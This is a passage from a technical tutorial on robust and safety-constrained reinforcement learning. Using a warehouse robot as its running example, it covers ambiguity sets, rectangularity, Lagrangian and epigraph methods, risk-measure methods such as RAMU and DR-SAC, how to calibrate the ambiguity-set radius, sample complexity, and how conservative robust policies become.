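Real causes often violate the assumption. Suppose the floor is either tiles or carpet. On tiles, the robot gets wedged with probability 0.2 and stays wedged with probability 0.4. On carpet, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. The expected total cost of a run that starts free is about 2.20 on tiles and 1.64 on carpet. The robust Bellman operator would combine the 0.2 from tiles with the 0.6 from carpet and return 2.81, although neither floor has that combination. This is still a valid upper bound, since adding the missing combinations only enlarges the set, but it makes the policy more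 cautious than necessary.

If rectangularity is dropped and the set can be any collection of kernels, even approximating the worst-case cost of a fixed policy is NP-hard, a result that Kitamura and colleagues credit to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). An NP-hard problem has no algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in its size, unless a widely believed conjecture of computer science is false. With only two floors, the designer can find the worst case by evaluating the policy on each. But gradient descent, which improves a policy by small steps, can still fail to find the best policy. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and two kernels, in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1 and another has 0.505, but every small change to the second makes it worse. Gradient descent stays at the second policy if it starts there and its steps are small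 enough. For larger finite sets of kernels, finding a policy close to the best is NP-hard in general.

The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes rectangularity as, in a precise sense, the minimal assumption under which dynamic programming can compute optimal policies. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The same holds under s-rectangularity if the uncertainty set is also convex and compact, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members and its own boundary. Without these conditions, the best policy may depend on past states. For example, if the floor is the same in every state, a robot that has slipped several times can infer that it is on tiles and slow down.

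### Different worst kernels for reward and cost

A safety budget causes trouble even when the set is rectangular. Suppose the robot comes to a junction where other traffic pushes it into a narrow aisle with probability $x$ and a wide one otherwise. The nominal value of $x$ is 0.5, and the ambiguity set allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6. In the wide aisle the robot earns a reward of 5 at no cost. In the narrow aisle a fast policy earns 10 at an expected cost of 5, while a slow policy earns 5 at no cost. (Discounting is left out.)

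From the junction, the fast policy's expected reward is $5+5x$ and its expected cost is $5x$. The worst kernel for reward has $x=0.4$, which gives an expected reward of 7, and the worst kernel for cost has $x=0.6$, which gives an expected cost of 3. If the safety budget is 2.8, the policy stays within it under the nominal kernel, where the expected cost is 2.5, but exceeds it under the worst kernel for cost.

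The usual way to handle a budget is a Lagrangian method, which maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ whenever the policy is over budget. With a single known kernel, $r-\lambda c$ is just another reward function, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it.

With $\lambda=1$, the fast policy's combined value at the junction is $5+5x-5x=5$ for every $x$. The opponent cannot lower this value by changing $x$, so a robust algorithm given the combined reward does not account for the rise in cost from 2.5 to 3. In general, folding evaluates reward and cost under the same kernel, while the worst reward and the worst cost may come from different kernels. The worst case of the difference is therefore never lower than the worst reward minus $\lambda$ times the worst cost. It is often higher, so folding often makes a policy look better than it is.

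The correct penalized value uses a separate worst case for each of the two terms, which gives $7-1\times3=4$ for the fast policy and 5 for the slow one. This value has no Bellman operator of the usual kind. Both policies have a combined value of 5 in each aisle and do the same thing at the junction, so any one-step calculation from the aisles' combined values gives them the same value at the junction, even though the correct values there are 4 and 5.

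Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that this is a general obstacle under (s,a)-rectangularity. Their theorem covers operators that allow greedy improvement, which means using the current values to choose the best action in each state separately. No such operator contracts at rate $\gamma$ to the correct combined value for every policy and every multiplier. This rules out the standard iterative methods, which work for robust problems without a budget and for budgets without an ambiguity set. The designer can still check a given policy by using one robust Bellman operator to compute its worst-case reward and another to compute its worst-case cost.

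### Strong duality for mixtures of policies

A Lagrangian method also needs strong duality, which means the best penalized value, at the multiplier that makes it lowest, must equal the best reward attainable within the budget. Otherwise the method can settle on the wrong multiplier even if its calculations are exact. Strong duality holds for ordinary constrained problems. Zhang and colleagues extend it to robust ones by enlarging the class of policies so that the agent can draw one policy at random from a list at the start of a run and follow it to the end. They define the robust value of this mixture as the average of the worst-case values of the individual policies.

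This definition makes reward and cost linear in the mixing probabilities, and strong duality follows if some mixture keeps the cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). However, it can overstate a mixture's worst-case cost. Suppose policy A has a contact probability of 0.1 on carpet and 0.3 on tiles, and policy B has the reverse. An equal mixture has a contact probability of 0.2 on either floor, but the definition gives 0.3 because it averages each policy's worst case. It never understates the worst-case cost, so a mixture that meets the constraint under this definition is within the budget on average, though individual runs may still follow a policy that exceeds it.

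Their algorithm is a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and the other adjusts the multiplier in response to the constraint values. The game stops when the average policy and average multiplier are nearly optimal against each other. The difficult step is finding the best policy for a given multiplier, a problem greedy methods cannot solve in general.

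Zhang and colleagues solve this problem for one kind of ambiguity set, Huber's contamination model, in which the next state comes from an arbitrary distribution instead of the nominal one with probability $\beta$. They also assume a fail state that the agent can never leave, where it earns no reward and violates every constraint as badly as possible. Sending the agent there is then the worst case for both reward and safety, so the conflict between kernels disappears. The problem becomes an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-\beta)$. If $\gamma=0.95$, a contamination of about 5 per cent lowers the discount factor to 0.90.

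This result depends heavily on the fail state. In their formulation, a constraint keeps a reward-like quantity above a threshold, and that quantity is zero after failure. A safety budget fits the same form only if the fail state incurs the highest possible cost at every step. A car that has left the track might satisfy this condition, and they tested the method in a car-racing simulator. The condition does not hold in a warehouse where a heavy load is worst for reward and a slippery floor is worst for cost.

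### The epigraph form and a withdrawn guarantee

Without such a fail state, most methods follow the gradient of the penalized objective. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show that this can fail even if strong duality holds. In their example with two kernels, one is worst for the objective and the other for the constraint. Changing an action improves the objective under the first kernel and worsens the constraint under the second by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so the method stops at a suboptimal policy.

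They prove that for every discount factor there is a problem with two kernels in which the penalized objective has a strict local minimum of this kind, with a value at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ above the true minimum. For $\gamma=0.9$ this gap is about 1.7, and a policy's total cost can be at most 10.

Their alternative uses the epigraph form, a standard device in constrained optimization. Let $f(\pi)$ be the worst-case objective, written as a cost to minimize, and $h(\pi)$ the worst-case safety cost minus the budget. The problem becomes

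$$\min_y\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\,\max\{f(\pi)-y,\;h(\pi)\}\le 0.$$

The number $y$ is a target for the objective. For a given target, an inner loop searches for the policy that minimizes the larger of two violations, that of the target and that of the budget. At each step it follows the gradient of whichever violation is larger. If the smallest achievable violation is zero or less, some policy meets both requirements and the outer loop lowers the target; otherwise it raises the target. The outer loop repeatedly halves the interval to find the lowest target that a safe policy can meet.

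The 2024 paper claimed that this algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, because following one gradient at a time avoids the cancellation. An erratum has since withdrawn the claim, because the proof treated two quantities as equal when they can differ. For example, the gradients $-1$ and $1$ each have size 1, but their average is 0. When the two violations are equal, or two kernels tie for worst, such averages reappear in the calculation and the method can stop too early. The reformulation is still correct, and so is the proof that gradients can cancel in a Lagrangian method.

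In the paper's experiments on small random problems with five constraints, the epigraph algorithm found safe policies with low objective costs in every setting, while the Lagrangian methods found none in some settings. These results do not show that the algorithm will always work well on such problems.

In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal policy for robust constrained problems is NP-hard, even with a finite, (s,a)-rectangular set of kernels, so no repair can restore the guarantee in general. Rectangularity lets the opponent choose independently in each state, but the opponent must still choose one cost function, either the objective or a constraint, for the whole run, which links the states again. The paper also corrects other researchers' earlier claim that gradient descent solves unconstrained robust problems with general ambiguity sets.

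Gradient descent has a guarantee if every policy has a unique worst-case kernel, or if every policy has a robust action-value function, which gives the worst-case cost of taking any action first and following the policy afterwards. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a positive probability of starting in every state. Problems without a safety budget meet the second condition if their uncertainty sets are (s,a)- or r-rectangular. Whether they also meet it with s-rectangular sets is an open question.

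NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and limits only the search for the best policy. The robust Bellman operator can still check whether a given policy is safe on a rectangular uncertainty set. A failed search may therefore leave the designer with a slow policy, or with none that passes the check, even though a better one exists, but the designer need not accept an unsafe policy.

### Risk measures over sampled models

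For a robot with cameras and continuous movements, the designer cannot store a value for every state or solve a maximization at each. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the explicit search for a worst case. Their framework, RAMU, starts from a probability distribution $\mu$ over transition models and applies a risk measure $\rho$ to it. The long-run cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ then satisfies

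$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{p\sim\mu_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The expectation covers the randomness within one model, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The risk measure covers the uncertainty about which model is right and puts more weight on models with high costs. A second equation of the same form applies to the reward and puts more weight on low values.

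Their theorem states that this problem is equivalent to a distributionally robust one:

$$\max_\pi\;\inf_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}^+}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}[J_{p,r}(\pi)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sup_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}[J_{p,c}(\pi)]\le b,$$

where $J_{p,r}$ and $J_{p,c}$ are the expected total reward and cost under model $p$. The sets $\mathcal{U}^+$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain reweightings of $\mu$, and the risk measure determines how far the weights may go. The argument is the one that turned conditional value at risk into a worst case, with models in place of outcomes.

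The theorem assumes that $\mu$ is rectangular, meaning it draws the model for each state and action independently, and that $\rho$ is coherent, meaning it satisfies the earlier axioms for risk measures. The algorithm also needs $\rho$ to be a distortion risk measure, which weights each value using only its rank and probability. The algorithm can then sort the sampled values instead of searching for the opponent's best choice, so training doesn't need a second agent to disturb the robot.

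One round of training works as follows.

1. The current policy acts in a single training environment, and the program stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. For each stored transition in a batch, the program creates five alternative next states. It multiplies the change in each coordinate by $1+x$, with $x$ drawn uniformly between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. If the robot moved 50 centimetres forward, the alternatives lie between 40 and 60 centimetres.
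3. At each alternative state the program computes the immediate cost plus the discounted future cost, using a neural network called a critic. It sorts the five results from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average. It does the same for rewards, from lowest to highest.
4. The program adjusts the critics so that their estimates come closer to these averages.
5. A standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm uses the critics to update the policy, switching between raising the reward and lowering the cost.

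In their main experiments, Queeney and Benosman used a risk measure called the Wang transform. With their setting, it weights five sampled costs, from largest to smallest, by about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the costs are 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the plain average is 1.6 and the weighted average is 2.2. In simulated tests, the resulting policies met their safety limits more often than policies from the same algorithm without the risk measure.

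The program only approximates the theorem's exact calculation. The weighted average approaches the true risk measure only as the number of sampled models grows. With five samples, the estimated cost is too low on average because the samples often miss the worst models. The program also uses one observed next state at a time, whereas the theorem first averages over all next states under each model. This raises the estimate because it lets the opponent choose the disturbance after seeing where the robot went. These two errors may not cancel, and the critics add their own approximation error.

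The choice of $\mu$ matters even if the calculation is exact, because reweighting cannot give weight to a model that $\mu$ excludes. In the version above, each coordinate changes in proportion to its observed movement, so if the robot did not move sideways in training, no sampled model makes it slide sideways. Queeney and Benosman note that the protection depends on the user's choice of $\mu$ and $\rho$.

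### A deep method that computes the worst case

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, keep the explicit worst case and solve its dual problem with neural networks. They extend soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm in which one network chooses actions, another estimates their value, and the agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions random. The method learns from recorded data and uses a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\delta$ around the nominal next-state distribution $\hat p_{s,a}$. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, including the bonus, the worst expected value is

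$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p_{s,a}}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

This is the dual formula for one decision with the signs reversed, because the opponent now lowers a reward. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of actions, alternating between exact updates of the values and the policy converges to the optimal robust policy.

When states and actions are continuous, searching for the best $\lambda$ at every state and action, as the formula requires, takes too long. DR-SAC instead trains a network to predict a suitable $\lambda$ from the state and action. As with the multipliers in the one-decision problem, an imperfect value only makes the policy more cautious. Cui and colleagues report that this change cuts training time by over 80 per cent compared with an earlier robust method for recorded data.

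The other difficulty is the expectation inside the logarithm. In recorded data with continuous states, each combination of state and action usually occurs once, with a single next state. With only that state in the formula, the expression reduces to $V(s')-\lambda\delta$. Its maximum is at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the ordinary value $V(s')$, so the radius has no effect. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data similar to its training data, and uses it to produce several possible next states.

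The convergence proof does not cover these networks. With few generated states, the formula still overstates the worst-case value on average, though by less than with one state. The ambiguity set is also centred on the autoencoder's distribution, so if the autoencoder never generates a rare accident, no distribution in the Kullback-Leibler ball includes it.

On five simulated tasks with changed conditions, DR-SAC earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary soft actor-critic. The comparison covers only reward, because DR-SAC has no safety budget. Adding one would require a second critic for the worst-case cost, and training would again have to handle different worst-case kernels for reward and cost.

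## Statistical results on choosing the radius

Every algorithm described so far takes the radius as given, so the designer has to choose it. A single radius has to cover both sampling error, which shrinks with more training data, and deployment shift, which extra data will not reduce.

### A radius for 1,000 trips

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips on carpet and touched something on 100 of them. A standard calibration of the chi-squared ball takes 3.84, the 95 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and divides it by the number of trips. The radius is then about 0.0038, and the worst-case contact rate is

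$$0.1+\sqrt{0.0038\times0.09}\approx0.119.$$

This is also the upper end of the ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors above 0.1. The policy stays well within its budget of 0.2.

A shift that doubles the contact rate to 0.2 needs a radius of about 0.111, some 29 times as large. The polished tiles, with a rate of 0.25, need 65 times as much. These multiples grow as trips accumulate:

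| Trips on carpet | 95% chi-squared radius | Worst-case contact rate | Radius for a doubled rate, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.159 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 0.119 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 0.00038 | 0.106 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 0.000038 | 0.102 | 2,900 |

With only 35 trips, the radius would have been 0.11, which happens to be almost large enough to cover the doubling. A designer who keeps applying the formula as more trips are recorded becomes more certain about the carpet but loses whatever protection the set gave against other floors.

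### Methods for sampling error

A concentration inequality limits the probability that an estimate lies far from the truth. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, apply one to a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution, which gives each of $N$ observations the probability $1/N$. If extreme outcomes are rare enough and $N$ is large enough, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ when its radius is

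$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of measurements that describe an outcome, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. (The case $m=2$ has a slightly different formula.)

Because of the exponent, reducing this radius takes many more trips. Halving it takes four times as many when there is one measurement and $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many when there are ten. With ten measurements, increasing the number of trips from a thousand to a million therefore roughly halves the radius.

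Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why they consider the formula too conservative for practical use. The constants are loose, so the probability that the ball excludes the true distribution is far below the stated $\beta$. Even when the ball excludes the true distribution, the worst-case cost over the ball may still be above the true cost. The formula also does not use the data, so a robot whose trips are nearly identical gets the same radius as one whose trips vary widely.

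A safety limit concerns only the expected cost, so the radius can be smaller than one chosen to cover the whole distribution. For f-divergence balls, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, justify radii such as $3.84/N$, which for large samples bound the expected cost with the stated confidence. Suppose the robot's log records which of 50 places each trip ended in. A chi-squared ball that contains the whole distribution over these places with 95 per cent confidence needs a radius of about 0.066, which gives a worst-case contact rate of 0.177, compared with 0.119 for a radius of $3.84/N$.

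Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the empirical distribution never contains a continuous true distribution, whatever the radius, because every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to each observed value. The worst-case cost over such a ball can still be a valid bound.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, apply a similar idea to Wasserstein balls. They choose the smallest ball containing at least one distribution under which the truly best decision is optimal. For the regression problems they study, this radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ however many measurements each data point contains, so four times as much data halves it. Both calibrations rely on large-sample approximations, so they guarantee little after twenty trips.

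The figure of 3.84 also applies only if the designer fixed the policy before counting the trips. If a learner compares 100 policies on the same 1,000 trips, a simple correction raises 3.84 to about 12.1 so that all 100 bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence. For a policy with an observed contact rate of 0.1, the worst case rises to 0.133.

When data are scarce, prior knowledge can help. A Bayesian designer starts from a prior distribution over contact rates and updates it with the observed trips. For the robot with two contacts in twenty trips, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 0.30 if the prior treats all rates as equally likely, and about 0.16 if the prior is equivalent to 100 earlier trips with ten contacts. The lower figure is reliable only to the extent that the earlier trips resemble the observed ones.

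Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, apply Bayesian inference to robust decision processes. They argue that confidence regions built from concentration inequalities make policies too conservative, so they optimize both the size and the position of the ambiguity set without requiring it to be a confidence region. An earlier version, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), reports that Bayesian sets can give much tighter safe estimates of a policy's return than methods that use no prior.

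Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend cross-validation or bootstrapping. In cross-validation, the designer might divide the 1,000 trips into five parts, train with several candidate radii on four of them, test the resulting policies on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Bootstrapping draws new samples from the recorded trips to see how much the results vary. Both methods can be used before deployment, but they rely only on data from the carpet, so a radius that does well on held-out carpet trips may be far too small for tiles.

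A theorem that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove in support of the method has the same limitation. If the radius shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the robust decision converges to the best decision for the distribution that produced the data. A designer wants this when the only concern is sampling error, but a robot trained on carpet and later moved to tiles would have the best policy for carpet and no margin for the change of floor.

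### Methods for deployment shift

The most direct way to size the set for a shift is to measure the shift. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) start from a fixed forecasting model and a separate sample of outcomes from the target population, where the decisions will apply. For each outcome, they compute the probability that the model assigned to values no larger than that outcome. If the model is right, 10 per cent of these probabilities lie below 0.1, 20 per cent below 0.2, and so on. Departures from this pattern show where the model puts too much or too little probability.

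Suppose the carpet model predicts that 20 per cent of trips will clear the shelf by less than 8 centimetres, but on tiles 20 per cent clear it by less than 5. The correction, which Zhou and colleagues call diagnostic transport, then maps a predicted clearance of 8 centimetres to 5. They apply it to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, which moves the ball's centre and changes the distances between outcomes.

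Their theorem gives a radius for the ball before the correction acts on it:

$$\varepsilon=\Delta\left[r_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible outcomes, $r_n$ bounds the error in the pattern estimated from $n$ target outcomes, and $m$ is the number of scenarios drawn from the model. The corrected set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Both terms shrink with more data and more computation, so this radius covers the uncertainty that remains after measuring the shift.

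The guaranteed radius can still be very large. For example, with clearances between 0 and 100 centimetres, 10,000 scenarios, 200 trips on tiles and 95 per cent confidence, a standard bound puts $r_n$ at about 0.105 and the radius at 12 centimetres if the correction is the same in every situation. In the earlier example with clearances of 0, 5 and 30 centimetres, a ball of that radius would raise the worst-case contact rate from 0.1 to about 0.67. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead tune the radius on past or held-out outcomes, aiming for 90 per cent coverage.

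The usual alternative is to refit the model on the new data, which works only if the model can represent the true distribution. A normal curve fitted to clearances with a long tail converges to the best normal fit, which is still some distance from the true distribution. A ball around that fit must have at least this distance as its radius to contain the true distribution, however large the sample. Diagnostic transport avoids this because its correction does not have to keep the model's original form.

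Zhou and colleagues tested this on four kinds of synthetic data. Refitting became competitive at large sample sizes when the shift simply moved a normal distribution. It did worse when the variance changed locally, when the tail was heavy and when a rare group of high outcomes appeared. They also used outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis, fitting a model to data from 2014–2016 and making monthly decisions from January 2017 using only data from earlier months. Over most of the period, losses relative to the best decision in hindsight were lower and steadier with diagnostic transport than with refitting.

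These results do not apply directly to a robot. The method handles one bounded outcome at a time and assumes independent observations from the target population. A robot's policy affects which situations it meets, whereas buying supplies for an outage doesn't change how long the outage lasts. Collecting data from the tiles also requires driving a robot on them, so the designer needs a supervised trial before relying on the radius.

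The radius can also vary with current conditions. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network on past forecast errors to predict a suitable radius from those conditions. The loss penalizes a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount, which pushes the prediction towards a value that 90 per cent of errors stay below.

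Guo tested the method on portfolios of 20 American shares, using data from 2018 to June 2026. The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data. The annual return was slightly lower (26.3 against 27.5 per cent), and the average loss on the worst 5 per cent of days was almost the same. But the learned radius covered only 75.5 per cent of the errors in the test period, well short of 90 per cent. Guo attributes the shortfall to a penalty on large radii and to selecting the model by its investment results. Removing the penalty left coverage at 75.3 per cent, so the penalty explains little of the shortfall. Another possible reason is that errors in the test period differed from those in the calibration period, which is the problem a radius for deployment shift has to solve.

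This method requires a history in which conditions varied and the recorded context indicated when forecasts were poor. A robot that has driven on rough and smooth carpet might learn to use a larger radius on smooth carpet, but it has no forecast errors from tiles to learn from.

Without such data, people set the radius by hand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often hand-pick the ambiguity set as a small ball around the nominal kernel. In RAMU, for example, Queeney and Benosman limit the perturbations to 20 per cent, with an average of 10 per cent. A designer can always choose such a number before deployment, based on a judgement about what might change. The designer can improve this judgement by, for instance, measuring wheel slip on several floors and choosing the smallest set that covers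 all the measurements. This gives no confidence level unless the designer also has reason to think that the future floor will resemble the tested ones.

### Safety margins for battery charging

In reinforcement learning, the program often cannot observe the error that the margin must cover. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) addresses this problem in a simulation of fast battery charging. The program chooses a current of up to 46 amperes and tries to reach 70 per cent charge quickly while keeping the voltage at or below 3.6 volts. As in ordinary Q-learning, one neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. A second network estimates the total future violation of the voltage limit, and the program normally considers only actions for which this estimate is zero.

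The program computes its safety margin from the second network's prediction errors:

1. For each recorded step, it adds the immediate violation to the discounted estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the current state. The result is the temporal-difference error, which is zero if the two estimates agree.
2. It places a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of these errors. The radius is $D\sqrt{(2/\ell)\log(1/(1-\beta))}$, where $D$ is the width of the range of possible errors, $\ell$ is the number of errors and $\beta$ is the confidence level, here 98 per cent.
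3. It finds the smallest margin $q$ that errors exceed with probability at most 2 per cent under every distribution in the ball. The calculation sets $q$ to the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
4. It counts every voltage above $3.6-q$ as a violation and retrains the network on the stricter limit.

Kandel and Moura ran the method ten times for 25 episodes each. The first episode of every run had no robust margin. Three of the remaining 240 exploratory episodes (1.25 per cent) broke the voltage limit. They consider this consistent with the 2 per cent target, although it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. Ordinary Q-learning with a simple penalty for exceeding the limit violated it regularly.

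Kandel and Moura call their guarantee idealistic because a temporal-difference error only approximates the error in the estimated violation. If the network wrongly predicts no future violation in two successive states, and none occurs between them, the temporal-difference error is zero. The radius formula also assumes independent errors from a fixed distribution, but successive steps resemble each other and the network changes during training.

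The margin mainly covers errors in what the program has learned about the present battery. It shrinks as the network improves and reaches zero in Kandel and Moura's noise-free illustration. The simulated battery has an internal resistance of 0.01 ohms. If ageing raised this by a fifth, the voltage at 46 amperes would rise by about 0.09 volts, and a policy operating at the voltage limit would exceed it. Kandel and Moura state that their method cannot handle changing dynamics, because old records would no longer describe the battery.

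### How many samples robust learning needs

Once the designer has fixed the radius, the next question is how many samples an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. Shi and colleagues bound this number for a simulator that draws from the nominal kernel, with rewards between 0 and 1 and (s,a)-rectangular sets of radius $\sigma$. Their algorithm estimates the kernel from observed frequencies, then repeatedly applies the robust Bellman operator. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples that brings the worst-case value within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one scales as follows.

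| Problem | Samples needed | Example: $SA=2{,}000$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity set | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 2 million |
| Total variation, $\sigma$ above $1-\gamma$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\sigma\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 million at $\sigma=0.2$ |
| Chi-squared, $\sigma$ near 1 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 20 million |

Under total variation, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and it needs fewer as the radius grows. With a chi-squared radius near 1, it needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, a factor of 10 in the example and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

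A single-decision example helps explain the difference between total variation and chi-squared balls. Suppose the true contact rate is either 0.001 or 0.002, and the designer must infer which from samples. With a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case rates are 0.101 and 0.102, so mistaking one for the other changes the result by only 0.001. With a chi-squared ball of radius 1, they are about 0.033 and 0.047, so the same mistake changes it by 0.014. The chi-squared opponent multiplies the probability of rare outcomes, which magnifies errors in estimating them, whereas the total variation opponent adds a fixed probability to the worst outcome that doesn't need to be estimated.

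In a sequence of decisions, the total variation opponent can also send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step. As in the contamination model, this acts much like a smaller discount factor, so learning needs fewer samples. The saving therefore comes partly from a more pessimistic objective.

The number of samples needed is less certain for smaller chi-squared radii. At $\gamma=0.9$, with a radius of 0.0038 for sampling error or 0.111 for a doubled contact rate, the known bounds range from about as many samples as ordinary learning to roughly ten times as many. When the data are recorded instead of drawn from a simulator, Shi and colleagues replace $SA$ with one divided by the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. If that pair appears only once in 100,000 steps, the factor in the example rises from 2,000 to 100,000.

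These results concern rewards without a safety budget, and all the samples come from the nominal kernel. They show how much data an algorithm needs to solve the robust problem for a given radius, but they do not help the designer determine whether that radius covers the deployment shift.

Some guarantees require a small radius. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) studies policies judged by their long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted total. It covers Kullback-Leibler balls and a family of f-divergences that includes chi-squared. (Its chi-squared divergence is half the one used here, so 0.0038 becomes 0.0019.) Its bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters, while ordinary learning needs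 samples in proportion to the mixing time. The bound holds only for a sufficiently small radius, because a larger set may contain kernels under which the long-run average depends on where the agent started. For example, a robot might become permanently wedged in one aisle. A designer who enlarges the radius to cover that shift loses the guarantee.

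## Calculations and experiments on how conservative robust policies are

Enlarging the ambiguity set also reduces performance. A robust policy is conservative if it gives up reward to guard against shifts that do not occur. In the extreme case, no policy passes the robust test, and the designer has to declare the task infeasible even though the robot could have done it safely.

### How caution adds up over 50 steps

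Suppose a run of the warehouse robot lasts 50 steps and the safety budget is 0.8 expected slips per run. The nominal slip probability is 0.01 at every step, which gives 0.5 expected slips. The ambiguity set allows a probability of up to 0.02. If the set is rectangular, so that the opponent chooses separately at each state, the worst case is 0.02 at all 50 steps. Expected slips then rise to 1.0, so the policy exceeds the budget.

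If no policy slips less often, the task is infeasible under this set. The designer can shorten the run to 40 steps, raise the budget or keep the robot out of service. But if only 5 of the 50 steps can deviate from the nominal probability, the worst case is $45\times0.01+5\times0.02=0.55$, and the task is feasible.

A robot that can slow down pays in speed instead. The table assumes that the slip probability is proportional to speed.

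| Steps that may deviate | Worst-case expected slips at the present speed | Highest speed within the budget, relative to the case with no deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 91% |
| 11 | 0.61 | 82% |
| 30 | 0.80 | 63% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50% |

If all 50 steps are assumed to be at their worst, the robot can drive only half as fast as the nominal model would allow. On unchanged carpet, it would then average 0.4 slips per run and leave half its budget unused.

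Whether this is too cautious depends on what causes the slips. If each step has an independent one-in-ten chance of crossing a wet patch, about 5 of the 50 steps deviate in a typical run, and the probability that all 50 do is $10^{-50}$. If the owner replaces the carpet with tiles, all 50 deviate, and 1.0 is the correct figure.

### Limits on the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, build such a limit into the robust problem. The opponent may depart from the nominal model at most $D$ times. In the version that is easy to solve, the decision-maker learns after each step whether a deviation occurred, and the program keeps count of how many the opponent has left. Written for costs, the worst expected cost from step $t$ with $d$ deviations left is

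$$V_t(s,d)=\min_a\max\Big\{c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p_{s,a}(s')V_{t+1}(s',d),\;\; c(s,a)+\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big\}.$$

The opponent either leaves the nominal distribution $\hat p_{s,a}$ in place or uses one deviation to impose a worse distribution. When it has no deviations left ($d=0$), it must leave the nominal distribution in place. The program works backwards from the last step. With up to five deviations, it stores six values for each state and step instead of one, so the extra computation is modest.

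The designer still has to choose $D$. If steps deviate independently with known probabilities, a formula from Mannor and colleagues gives a limit that the number of deviations will stay within at a chosen confidence level. For 50 steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of deviating, the formula gives a limit of 11 at 95 per cent confidence, while the exact binomial calculation gives 9. A limit of 11 corresponds to 0.61 expected slips. The independence assumption fails for the tiles, where this limit would understate the expected slips by 0.39.

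The robot also usually cannot tell when a step has deviated. Mannor and colleagues have in mind events that the pilot notices, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, but a step with a slip probability of 0.02 looks exactly like one with 0.01. The designer can still use the recursion to check a fixed policy by replacing the minimum over actions with the policy's own choice, because then only the imagined opponent needs to know the count.

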